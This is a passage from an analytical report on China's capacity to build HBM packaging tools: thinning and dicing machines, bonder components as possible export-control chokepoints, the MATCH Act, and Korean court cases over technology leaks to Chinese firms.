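JSG, a Chinese maker of crystal-growing furnaces, is much harder to assess. TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) includes JSG's thinning tools in a list taken from a post on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, but names no model or customer for them. It also lists coating and bonding equipment from Kingsemi. A temporary bonder needs both functions, but the entry does not specify that Kingsemi makes one.

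AMEC's plasma dicing machine reached verification with major Chinese customers in 2026, according to Park. In June 2025, AMEC's list of packaging products, as reported by TrendForce, included etching, deposition and inspection but not dicing. The company may have developed the machine quickly, or it may have counted it as an etcher. Either way, it had a strong starting point. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that more than 8,800 AMEC process chambers were in use on over 220 production lines by the end of June.

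AMEC also makes etchers for vias, which are much narrower than dicing lanes and in that respect harder to cut. The new difficulty in plasma dicing is that the wafer sits on plastic tape, which the plasma can overheat.

| Company | Tool | Milestone reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwatsing | GP300 and GM300 thinning machines | Qualified tool; fleet growing | Exchange filings |
| Hwatsing | Thinning machine for advanced memory, probably the GH300 | First shipments; qualified according to Hwatsing | Exchange filings, Korean press |
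| JSG | Thinning machine | Unclear | One line in a news summary |
| AMEC | Plasma dicing machine | Working prototype; validation under way | Korean press |

None of these companies has shown that it has reached the fourth milestone for HBM. Hwatsing also sells to packaging companies and does not disclose how many of its twenty-odd machines thin DRAM for stacking. China's tools are least proven in temporary bonding and in cutting finished dies, although U-Precision says leading customers use its dicing tools.

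### Whether thinning or bonding would take longer

Bonding would probably hold China back longer than thinning. Hwatsing has repeat business from memory makers, while no Chinese thermocompression bonder is publicly known to have qualified for HBM. A state also needs fewer grinders than bonders. If a grinder thins ten wafers an hour (an invented figure) and each wafer holds 450 dies, it can supply four or five bonders, each handling 1,000 dies an hour. A hundred bonders would then need about 22 grinders. Hwatsing says it has room to build up to six thinning machines a month. At that rate, 22 would take about four months, though Hwatsing has never shipped that many a month for long.

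A state could also make thinning easier by settling for shorter stacks. An eight-high stack can use 50-micrometre dies, which are eight times as stiff as 25-micrometre dies, and the same 3-micrometre variation is 6% of their thickness instead of 12%. Shorter stacks are easier to bond too, but even an eight-high stack needs a bonder that can make eight good joints in a row.

Spare parts could reverse this judgement. Hwatsing is developing its own wheels, spindles and ceramic tables, partly to replace imports, as part of a research project that runs to 2030. The wheels and spindles were still at the design stage in June 2026. Hwatsing also reports that it has finished developing the spindle module for its next thinning machine, but that module may contain a spindle bought from a supplier.

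Grinding wheels would run short first after a cut-off, because they wear out in normal use and both Chinese and Japanese grinders need them. But they are small enough to stockpile, and a poor domestic wheel would still grind, though wafers would need more polishing and more of them would break. Spindles would be harder to do without. If Hwatsing still relied on foreign spindles when supplies stopped, it could finish only as many grinders as it had spindles in stock, and a domestic replacement could take longer than the work on bonders.

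## Precision parts inside the tools

A state that builds its own bonders may still depend on foreign motors, sensors and heaters, much as Hwatsing builds grinders while still trying to replace imported spindles and wheels. Supplier countries could then slow it down by withholding parts. For thermocompression bonders, this dependence looks limited, because most of the parts are good industrial components that China either already makes or could stockpile cheaply. The most likely exception is the fast heater in the bond head.

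### What each part has to do

Linear motors move the bond head and the stage. They work like ordinary electric motors unrolled flat, so they push in a straight line without gears or screws. Carrying a die 300 millimetres in 0.3 seconds (invented figures) would require an acceleration of about 13 metres per second squared, or 1.4 times gravity, which industrial linear motors routinely reach.

The moving parts run on rollers or on air bearings like those in many grinder spindles. The film of air removes friction and wear but compresses slightly under load. If it compressed by 1 micrometre for every 100 newtons, pressing with 300 newtons would shift the head by 3 micrometres. Good roller guides are probably accurate enough for a bonder that places dies to within 2 micrometres, so a state could do without air bearings.

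Position encoders measure where the stage is by reading fine lines on a glass or steel scale. Because independent errors add as squares, an encoder error of 0.2 micrometres would add almost nothing to a total of 2 micrometres. Temperature is the main difficulty, so the best scales use materials that hardly expand as they warm. A cheaper scale can work if its errors repeat, because engineers can measure them against a calibrated glass plate and correct them in software.

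The heater has the most demanding requirements. It is often made of aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well but not electricity, with a metal heating track inside. A plate measuring 20 by 20 by 3 millimetres weighs about 4 grams and needs roughly 600 watts to warm by 200 degrees per second, or twice that to match the rate Besi quotes. At 200 degrees per second, any spot that lags by 25 milliseconds is 5 degrees too cold, which is the most that Colosimo and colleagues allowed. The plate must also stay flat and survive about 3 million cycles of heating and cooling a year if the head completes a bond every 6.9 seconds for 6,000 hours.

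A force sensor detects when the die touches the stack and measures how hard the head is pressing. A head descending at 1 millimetre per second travels a micrometre in a millisecond, so the sensor and controller have to react within about a millisecond. The sensor need not be exotic. If the head is driven by a voice coil motor, the machine can also estimate the force from the motor's current, because the two are proportional.

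The cameras and lenses have to find alignment marks to within a few tenths of a micrometre. The image can be blurrier than that, because software averages many pixels along each edge. If one pixel gives an edge's position to within 0.5 micrometres, averaging a hundred independent pixels gives it to within about 0.05. Keeping the cameras still relative to each other is harder than getting a sharp picture.

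A motion controller coordinates these parts. It has to shut off the heater within 10 milliseconds to avoid overshooting by 2 degrees, and it has to stop the head even faster. Industrial controllers update thousands of times a second, which is fast enough, so the hard part is mostly the software that the bonder maker writes for them.

Some poor parts reduce a tool's output more than others. In Kulicke & Soffa's film process, heating takes eight times as long as alignment. Worse motors and cameras that doubled the alignment time would cut the machine's output by about 5 per cent, while a heater that took twice as long would cut it by 29 per cent and could also damage the joints.

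### Foreign makers and Chinese substitutes

| Part | Performance needed for current HBM (estimates) | Well-known foreign makers | Possible Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear motor | Acceleration of 1 to 2 times gravity | Akribis (Singapore), Tecnotion (Netherlands), Aerotech (United States) | Han's Motor |
| Air bearing | Micrometre-level stiffness under load; optional | New Way (United States), Physik Instrumente (Germany) | U-Precision |
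| Position encoder | Repeatable to about 0.2 µm | Heidenhain (Germany), Renishaw (United Kingdom), Magnescale (Japan) | Yuheng Optics |
| Fast ceramic heater | About 200°C per second, even to within 5°C, for millions of cycles | Watlow (United States), Kyocera (Japan) | Kematek; bonder makers themselves |
| Force sensor | Response in about a millisecond, up to 300 newtons | Kistler (Switzerland), HBK (Germany) | Keli Sensing |
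| Alignment optics and camera | Marks located to a few tenths of a micrometre | Mitutoyo (Japan), Basler (Germany) | MLOptic, Hikrobot |
| Motion controller | Thousands of updates a second | ACS (Israel), Beckhoff (Germany) | Googol Technology |

Toolmakers rarely name their suppliers, so these companies may not make the parts in a Hanmi or Besi bonder. There also seems to be no public test of any of the Chinese parts in an HBM bonder, so they are possible but unproven substitutes.

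China is probably strongest in cameras, motors and controllers, because its electronics factories use them in enormous numbers. But many Chinese industrial cameras still depend on Japanese image sensors. U-Precision has a good background for making air bearings because it developed wafer stages for Chinese lithography machines, which need much finer positioning than a thermocompression bonder.

The heater is harder to judge. Kematek's ceramic heaters are mainly for deposition chambers, where they hold a whole wafer at a steady temperature, while a bond head needs rapid temperature changes. By their own accounts, Quick Intelligent and PrecisioNext have each found or made a fairly fast heater, but neither has disclosed where the ceramic comes from or how long it lasts.

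Catalogue figures would not settle these doubts. Catalogues often give most prominence to an encoder's resolution, the smallest step it can register, which may be far finer than its accuracy. A heater's top heating rate does not indicate how long it will last. At one cycle every 6.9 seconds, testing a heater for 3 million cycles would take about eight months. Engineers could shorten the test by running the heater without handling dies, but skipping it would risk failures on the production line.

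Parts makers also learn from their customers, and demand from Chinese bonder makers has been weak. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that Chinese companies' share of the world market for bonding and other conventional packaging tools fell between 2019 and 2024, while their share in polishing, etching and deposition tools rose. These figures are only a rough guide to what China can make, because they predate the recent thermocompression orders and leave out machines that a conglomerate builds for its own use.

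### What would make a part a useful chokepoint

Controls on a part could seriously delay a state's bonder program only if the part meets four conditions. Few companies must make it, so that a few governments can agree to withhold it. The state must have no substitute that would do the job, even one of lower quality. The part must have few civilian uses, or controls will hurt many other buyers. Customs officers must also be able to recognise it.

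| Part | Few makers? | No adequate substitute? | Few civilian uses? | Recognisable in trade? | Value as a chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear motor | No | No | No | No | Very low |
| Air bearing | Partly | No, because rollers may do | Partly | Partly | Low |
| Position encoder | Only the best grades | Probably not for current HBM | No | By model, but not by purpose | Low; higher for hybrid bonding |
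| Fast ceramic heater | Probably | Uncertain | Partly | Partly, if made for a bond head | Moderate |
| Force sensor | No | No | No | No | Very low |
| Alignment optics and camera | No | Probably not | No | No | Low |
| Motion controller | No | Probably not | No | By model, but not by purpose | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for the heater could easily change. If Chinese heaters crack after a few weeks, the part would be a real chokepoint for a while. If Quick's or PrecisioNext's heaters last for a year, no part in the table would meet the second condition.

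Even if heaters were scarce, it would be hard to keep the state from getting enough of them. A hundred bonders with two heads each need only 200 heaters, plus spares. A thousand plates of the size described above would weigh about 4 kilograms and fit in a suitcase. A customs officer might recognise a heater with vacuum holes for holding a die, but a plain ceramic plate with two wires could be for a medical analyser.

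### Whether the highest grades are different

The obvious objection to controls on parts is that machine tools, medical devices and printers use most of them too. Suppose a thousand Chinese companies buy precision encoders and ten of them build bonders (invented figures). A ban would hurt 99 other businesses for every bonder maker. Bonder makers could also still get encoders, because any of the other 990 businesses could resell a few.

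Supporters of controls can reply that far fewer companies buy the highest grades. If only fifty companies bought the best encoders, including all ten bonder makers, the ban would hurt four other companies for each bonder maker, and officials could realistically check what all fifty were doing.

The reply holds only if the bonder needs parts of the highest grade. If the encoder may contribute at most a tenth of the permitted error, a thermocompression bonder for HBM4 needs an encoder accurate to 200 nanometres. By the same rule, a wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder that aligns to within 100 nanometres needs position sensors accurate to 10 nanometres. Controls on the best encoders, stages and optics could therefore slow hybrid bonding but barely affect thermocompression, so they would do little to stop a state from making current HBM.

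### What Chinese toolmakers disclose

Among the toolmakers' filings, Hwatsing's give the best evidence on imported parts. The company has not finished replacing these parts in its grinders, which suggests that a toolmaker can win repeat orders years before all its parts are made domestically.

The disclosures about bonders cover skills more than suppliers. Neither Quick's account of its bonder nor Naura's account of buying Nuohe Jianwei includes the share of a bonder's parts that is foreign. A company can develop its own bond head and still buy the encoder and the ceramic from abroad.

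American officials have indirect evidence that the dependence is substantial across chipmaking tools in general. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that Chinese toolmakers kept buying parts from allied countries after losing access to American ones, and that this significantly weakened the US controls. McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, named Japan and the United States as the two largest suppliers of subsystems.

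According to the same testimony, toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing parts from several vendors, so any single supplier may not matter much. A Chinese company that has already redesigned a machine around Japanese parts has also gained experience that could help it replace those parts.

US rules also suggest that Chinese companies can already make some tool parts to foreign designs. An end-use rule from BIS, the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, refers to a temporary licence for less restricted parts that Chinese companies make at the direction of American or allied companies. The rule does not list the parts, and the "less restricted" category probably excludes those that are hardest to make.

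### Controls on parts so far

American companies generally cannot sell parts to China's largest toolmakers, because the US government has put most of them on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. Japan and the Netherlands have no equivalent list. According to McGuire, allied countries restrict only parts specially designed for the tools they ban from China altogether. A standard encoder or linear motor would not normally count as specially designed.

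Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* that "there are many parts that Europe and Japan can backfill". This matters especially for bonders, because most well-known makers of the encoders, force sensors and precision optics they use are European or Japanese.

Hwatsing's record suggests that a ban on American parts can do little by itself. CSET notes that the United States added Hwatsing to the Entity List in December 2024. The next year, Hwatsing's revenue from thinning and related machines nearly quadrupled. Some of those machines may have contained American parts bought before the listing, so if the ban lasts, it could still hurt the company, but there is no sign yet that it has.

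There are several US proposals for closing the gap. McGuire recommended extending US rules on foreign-made goods to all Chinese toolmakers, which would also block parts from allies, and exempting any ally that adopted equivalent controls. In a bipartisan letter reported by Business Standard, members of Congress urged the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also called for countrywide controls on chokepoint tools and components.

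### The MATCH Act

The most detailed proposal is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. It would give the administration 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would impose its own controls on their exports. The bill covers components as well as complete machines. It names tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias (TSVs), but not bonders.

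Later that month, the bill's main sponsor offered a softer version in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It extended the deadline to 240 days and dropped the explicit reference to TSV tools. It also listed example components for officials to consider, including electrostatic chucks, radio-frequency generators, optics and lasers. Electrostatic chucks hold wafers in vacuum chambers, and radio-frequency generators power plasmas. A thermocompression bonder needs good optics, but a basic one uses neither a vacuum chamber nor a plasma. Controls on the listed parts would therefore hinder via etching and the plasma treatment for hybrid bonding more than thermocompression bonding.

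The bill's definition of a chokepoint also differs from the four conditions above. It covers a component if no "country of concern", such as China, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. A German encoder could therefore qualify even if a Chinese one worked well in a bonder. The definition does not depend on how many civilian businesses use the part or whether customs officers could recognise it.

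A different provision could matter more for bonders. Both versions treat Chinese toolmakers' sites as restricted facilities and would eventually prohibit foreign companies from sending them a very wide range of goods. The first version named fifteen Chinese companies of particular concern, including Naura, Piotech, AMEC and Hwatsing, but none of the three makers of thermocompression bonders discussed above. The general definition would probably cover those three too, because it includes any company based in China that produces chipmaking equipment. Such controls depend on who is buying, which avoids the problem of recognising the part but makes front companies more useful.

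The bill would cover foreign products that contain American parts or chips presumed to be made with American technology. McGuire argues that practically all advanced chips are made with it. Encoder heads, cameras and motion controllers all contain chips. A bare ceramic heater or air bearing usually does not, so the bill would cover it only if it had other American content or its maker relied on controlled American technology. The bill might therefore be least effective at restricting the part that is hardest to replace.

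Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. In June, its sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That version kept the same examples of components but would require officials to consult allies when identifying chokepoints. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill.

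Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch objections to the plan at a meeting of trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Zeiss, the German supplier of ASML's optics, warned that the measures would put a disproportionate burden on European companies. This opposition matters because controls on bonder parts could hardly work without Europe.

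### Whether wider controls would slow a state down

If Europe and Japan stopped selling parts to Chinese toolmakers, the toolmakers could still look for second-hand ones. The House Select Committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chip factories had upgraded older ASML scanners with parts from the secondary market and help from outside engineers. Second-hand parts for bonders should be easier to find than parts for scanners, because a used machine tool or measuring machine may contain a suitable encoder.

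Controls could also strengthen Chinese suppliers in the long run. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that US restrictions pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic tools they would otherwise have avoided. CXMT, which lost access to American equipment in January 2025, has since become an important testing ground for Chinese toolmakers. The same could happen with parts, since a Chinese bonder maker that can buy a German encoder has little reason to help a local supplier improve. The effect would probably be strongest for heaters, because a maker of fast heaters needs bonder companies to test its products, while Chinese encoder and camera makers already have thousands of other customers.

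A state that expected a cut-off could buy parts in advance. Standard encoders, motors and cameras keep for years and would fit many designs. At Hanmi's prices, 500 finished thermocompression bonders would cost $1 billion, and the parts for them should cost well under that. By comparison, the House Select Committee reports that China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024.

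Heaters are harder to stockpile because each must fit a particular bond head and suit the dies it will handle. A state could order them in quantity only after settling on a design. If foreign supply stopped before then, it would have to make its own.

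## How engineers, documents and purchased machines carry the knowledge

A state that has stockpiled motors, encoders and heaters still needs people who can build a working bonder from them. Chinese chip companies have repeatedly obtained technical knowledge abroad, sometimes legally and sometimes, as South Korean courts have found, through theft. The best-documented cases involve memory processes, cleaning machines and lithography. No public case involves the design of a thermocompression bonder, so these cases are better evidence of how knowledge moves than of what Chinese bonder makers already know.

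### Hiring experienced engineers

Engineers who have worked on a machine for years have tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and rarely write down. Someone who has calibrated fifty bonders may be able to tell from a pattern of bad joints whether the heater, a camera or the frame is at fault. A newcomer working from the machine's drawings would have to test each part.

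China's prototype EUV scanner is an example of what such people can do. Former ASML engineers built it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and finished it in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates extreme ultraviolet light. It had produced no working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025, and still had produced none in August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Reuters relied mainly on anonymous sources, who said that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

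China's recruits included recently retired Chinese-born engineers and Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. From 2019, China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). At those rates, signing bonuses for twenty bonder engineers would cost $8 million to $14 million, as much as four to seven of Hanmi's machines.

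The veterans could not bring all the knowledge the prototype needed. It lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders have struggled to get optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML. An ASML engineer may know exactly how a mirror has to perform without knowing how Zeiss polishes it. Similarly, a recruit from a foreign bonder maker might know how evenly a bond head must heat but not how the supplier makes the ceramic.

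Each engineer also knows only part of a machine. The EUV project involves thousands of engineers at a network of companies and institutes. A bonder is much simpler, and a dozen well-chosen people could probably know enough between them about its bond head, cameras, motion control, software and calibration. Service engineers might be especially useful because they have seen the same model fail in many factories.

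Hiring these people is often legal. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that CXMT recruited from Micron, Taiwan's memory industry and the German companies Infineon and Qimonda, and distinguishes normal recruitment from cases in which engineers also bring trade secrets. Former employers can sometimes stop a move. The Korean law firm Yoon & Yang (2025) describes winning an injunction against an HBM engineer who had joined an American competitor despite a two-year non-compete agreement. Enforcement is harder once an engineer is in China. ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

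### Leaked documents

Documents carry what somebody has written down, such as settings, dimensions and the order of steps. The largest Korean leak case concerns Samsung's Process Recipe Plan for DRAM, which lists about 600 manufacturing steps and the equipment and conditions for each. Samsung began mass production with this process in February 2016, after five years of research and an investment of 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion), according to Shaik (2025), in *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*.

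Prosecutors in South Korea allege that a Samsung researcher copied the key information by hand into a notebook before leaving for CXMT in 2016. In December 2025 they indicted ten people, five of them in custody, under the country's industrial technology protection law over leaks to CXMT (Yang and Pan, 2025, *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*). The researcher was still in China, according to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025), so a Korean court may never hear that part of the case in full.

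Courts have convicted at least two other former Samsung employees of leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. On 22 April 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former researcher named Jeon to seven years in prison. Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) includes Jeon among the ten people indicted, but Lee (2026), in *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, dates Jeon's indictment to May 2025. In July 2025, an appeals court cut the sentence of the second employee, a former department head, from seven years to six, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025).

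CXMT had to adapt Samsung's recipe. Prosecutors say the company adjusted and tested the process to suit its own equipment, and it reached production only in 2023. Diep Anh reports a 98.2 per cent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's. If that figure counts process steps, about eleven of the 600 differed. Such a close match is strong evidence of copying, but finding the right settings for even eleven steps can take a long time.

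A stolen bonding recipe would have the same weakness, because its temperatures, forces and timings would suit one die on one model of bonder.

Records of past mistakes might be more useful. They are the closest a document comes to tacit knowledge, because they can record which faults occurred and what fixed them. In May 2025 an appeals court sentenced a Chinese employee to five years in prison for leaking secrets from SK hynix, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*. The employee had printed about 4,000 pages on solutions to manufacturing problems shortly before joining Huawei in 2022.

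### The SK hynix packaging cases

Two Korean cases involve HBM packaging or bonding directly, but neither is good evidence that China obtained useful bonding technology.

In May 2025, prosecutors charged a former employee of SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary with taking documents on image sensors and hybrid bonding in 2022, while seeking a job at Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. The employee allegedly took more than 11,000 images of company data, according to Tsai and Chen's *Ex-SK Hynix employee charged in South Korea for leaking chip tech*. Asia Business Daily's *Ex-SK Hynix Employee Took 77 Photos of HBM Technology on iPad* reported that the indictment listed 77 photos of material on hybrid bonding. SK hynix said this material concerned wafer-to-wafer bonding, not the hybrid bonding it was developing for HBM.

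The trial court sentenced the employee to 18 months for leaking the image sensor secrets but acquitted them of leaking the bonding material. The Seoul High Court upheld both decisions, according to *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, August 2026). The employee was acquitted because the bonding material did not count as "advanced technology" under a government list, not because the court found that the employee hadn't taken it.

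Even if all 77 photos had reached China, they would probably have added little. YMTC already bonds whole wafers in volume, and polishing methods for whole wafers don't transfer directly to the individual dies that HBM makers want to bond. The authorities also recovered most of the leaked secrets, though the employee had quoted some of them in a résumé sent to a Chinese company.

The other case began the same month, when police at Incheon airport arrested a former employee of an SK hynix subcontractor. They suspected the employee of trying to take HBM packaging technology to China, according to Fan and Li in *South Korea intercepts SK Hynix HBM China-bound tech leak*. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected SK hynix HBM tech leaker arrested boarding flight to China* adds that the suspect allegedly took the data around the time of resigning at the start of the year. It also mentions 11,000 images and an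 application to HiSilicon, but it probably confuses two suspects surnamed Kim. The accusation is unproven, and if the police acted in time, the data may never have left South Korea.

### Drawings of a whole machine

A case involving a deposition machine is closer to copying a bonder. The former Samsung department head convicted over CXMT returned to South Korea in 2021 and the next year joined team leaders from Korean toolmakers to develop a machine with a Chinese investor. According to Biz Hankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China*, the group took 1,120 drawings from the toolmaker Eugene Technology, 130 drawings of one of its units, and a list of 3,200 parts with their costs, materials and suppliers. Engineers at Xincai, a new company in Shanghai, used Eugene's drawings to redraw their own machine.

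Drawings and parts lists fill some of the gaps that a teardown leaves. Drawings normally specify the tolerance of each part, and a parts list identifies the supplier of an unlabeled component. Neither shows how to meet a difficult tolerance or calibrate the finished machine. The former team leaders could have supplied some of that knowledge, so the drawings and the team leaders together were more dangerous than the drawings alone.

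The length of the parts list is also a rough guide to a machine's complexity. Eugene's machine needed 3,200 entries, while an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components, though the two counts aren't directly comparable because one entry can cover many identical screws. A bonder's list might be about as long as Eugene's, which a small company could manage.

It is unclear how far Xincai got. Asia Business Daily's *Gang That Leaked Core Semiconductor Technology to China* reports that the group used the drawings to make equipment. In Biz Hankook's partly dramatised account, the project halted after South Korean intelligence noticed it in 2023. Neither account describes a finished machine running in a factory.

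### Studying machines already bought

Taking a purchased machine apart reveals little about its calibration and control. The EUV project tries to learn more from old machines by making disassembly and reassembly routine. Reuters reported that about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and earn bonuses for successful reassembly. The films can preserve the order of assembly for the next team, but not ASML's reasons for choosing a particular material or tolerance.

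Old machines also supply parts. The Shenzhen team used components from older ASML machines, which made the prototype possible but may not help with a production fleet. A team could build one copy of a bonder using the heater and cameras from a used one, but to build a hundred it would need a hundred used bonders or a supplier of those parts.

China's packaging companies have an advantage because they already run imported bonders. Their operators can record how the machines behave on real products and which faults recur. A memory maker could share this experience with a domestic toolmaker without stealing documents, though its purchase contract might forbid it.

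Buying a controlled machine is harder. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*, prosecutors allege that two people used another company as the supposed buyer of a chipmaking machine from Dynatex International that was really for a Chinese company. A state would need very few successful purchases of this kind if it wanted a machine only to study, but dozens to equip a factory.

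### Buying companies and patents

A state that bought a foreign toolmaker could get its staff, drawings, calibration procedures, supplier contracts and unfinished designs all at once. But some staff might resign, and export controls might stop others from helping the new owner.

Governments can also block the sale of a toolmaker to a foreign buyer. In 2016 a Chinese state-backed investor bought Mattson Technology, an American toolmaker, but later that year President Obama blocked a Chinese purchase of the American business of Aixtron, a German toolmaker. South Korea's industry ministry planned rules against leaks through a less direct route, in which a foreign private equity fund buys a Korean company, according to Taipei Times (2023). After a cut-off, China probably couldn't buy foreign toolmakers. Its own toolmakers could still buy one another, as Naura did with Nuohe Jianwei, but that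 only brings together knowledge already in the country.

Patents are easier to buy but contain less knowledge. CXMT acquired DRAM patents that came from Qimonda, which gave it legal rights and a description of each invention. But a patent does not have to include the hundreds of settings that make a factory profitable.

Patents on thermocompression bonders are also public, so a Chinese engineer can read them for free. Hanmi and Hanwha argued over theirs in a Seoul courtroom in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*). A Korean patent could stop a Chinese company from selling a copied bonder in South Korea, but not from using it in China.

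### Suppliers who serve both sides

A supplier that works closely with a chipmaker learns how the chipmaker uses its machines, and can take that knowledge to its next customer. In June 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for the vice president of an SK hynix partner company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company*. The partner had learned SK hynix's cleaning recipes and part of its transistor process while working with the chipmaker, and leaked them to a Chinese competitor around 2018. The court also upheld a fine of 1 billion won (about $700,000) for the partner.

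Through former employees of Samsung's subsidiary SEMES, the same people obtained drawings of a SEMES cleaning machine and used them to develop machines for export to China. The SEMES machine dries wafers with carbon dioxide in a state between liquid and gas, which protects fine circuits from damage.

In an earlier SEMES case, prosecutors in May 2022 charged two of the company's former researchers and two employees of parts suppliers with building cleaning machines identical to those that SEMES sold only to Samsung (Lim, *What Is the Core Technology of the 'Korea's First Developed' Semiconductor Equipment*). In July, Matei reported that former SEMES employees, whose buyer was a Chinese company, had received 18-month sentences for stealing the technology for 14 cleaning machines between March 2018 and December 2021 (*Ex-Samsung employees sentenced to jail for leaking tech to China*, 2022).

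A team of the machine's designers and parts suppliers is unusually capable, because the designers know how the machine works and the suppliers know how to make its parts. It may lack the chipmaker's knowledge of how to run the machine at good yield.

Makers of small, specialised parts are also targets. In May 2025, police arrested a suspect at Gimpo airport over technology for making capillaries, the fine tools that guide wire in older packaging methods, according to Asia Business Daily's *Capillary Manufacturing Technology in Semiconductor Packaging*. *대전공소청, 국내 반도체 검사부품 기술 중국서 사용한 전직 직원 3명 기소* (김, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged three former employees of a maker of chip-testing parts with using that company's data at a Chinese company. Both cases are allegations. A state short of grinding wheels or bond-head heaters would have a similar reason to approach the people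 who make them.

Suppliers can also legally pass experience from one customer to another. If a bonder maker fixes a fault at SK hynix and then ships the improved model to China, the Chinese customer benefits from the fix. A cut-off would end this transfer, but Chinese factories would keep the machines and what their staff had learned.

### How much time the transfers saved

The saving is easy to define but hard to measure:

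time saved = time needed without the transfer − time actually taken

CXMT obtained Samsung's recipe in September 2016, according to Son and colleagues, and began mass production of comparable DRAM in 2023. CXMT therefore took about seven years to reach mass production with the recipe, while Samsung had taken five to develop the process.

The recipe may still have helped. Samsung had decades of experience with DRAM, whereas CXMT was a new company that had to build a factory and hire almost everyone. If CXMT would have needed ten to twelve years without the transfers (an invented range), they saved it three to five years. The stolen recipe can't explain all of that saving, because CXMT also had experienced recruits, Qimonda's patents and a great deal of public money.

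Jeon testified in August 2026 that CXMT's leaders had planned from the start to use Samsung's recipe and had no research institute of their own (Farooqui, 2026, *Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets*). If so, CXMT would have needed far longer without the recipe. But Jeon, already convicted, had a reason to present the theft as the company's idea.

The 14 cleaning machines are a better guide to copying a tool. Former SEMES employees with more than a decade of experience produced machines for a Chinese buyer less than four years after the theft. A cleaning machine is closer in scale to a bonder than an EUV scanner is, although it does not have to place a die to within 2 micrometres. The team may also have had help from Korean parts suppliers, which a cut-off state would lack.

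The EUV project suggests a similar saving on a much longer timescale. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019, eighteen years later. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) predicts that China will produce EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s, about twelve to fourteen years after China's prototype. If it is right, China will get from prototype to commercial production four to six years faster than ASML did. Former ASML staff would account for only part of the difference, since China also knows from ASML's success which approach works.

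Others are more optimistic about when the prototype will produce working chips. The Chinese government wants them by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to volume production.

Announcements about individual parts of the machine are weak evidence that the whole machine will be ready earlier. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source that it said was 90 per cent domestic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the device produced only 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls.

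Experienced foreign engineers could plausibly cut a year or two from the development of a thermocompression bonder, mostly by avoiding wrong designs and finding faults sooner. They would save less time on customer trials, because the new machine would still have to make thousands of stacks before anyone could trust its yield.

### What the loss estimates are worth

Prosecutors estimate that the CXMT leaks cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) in sales in 2024, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. The prosecutors put the eventual damage at tens of trillions of won or more. The first figure may be roughly right, but the second is too vague to use.

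An estimate of Samsung's lost sales depends on what would have happened without the leaks. Some of CXMT's customers would have bought from SK hynix or Micron instead of Samsung, and some would have bought less memory at a higher price. CXMT might also have entered the market later. As an example with invented figures, if CXMT took 5 trillion won in sales from all its rivals, and 40 per cent of that would have gone to Samsung, then Samsung lost 2 trillion won in revenue and less in profit.

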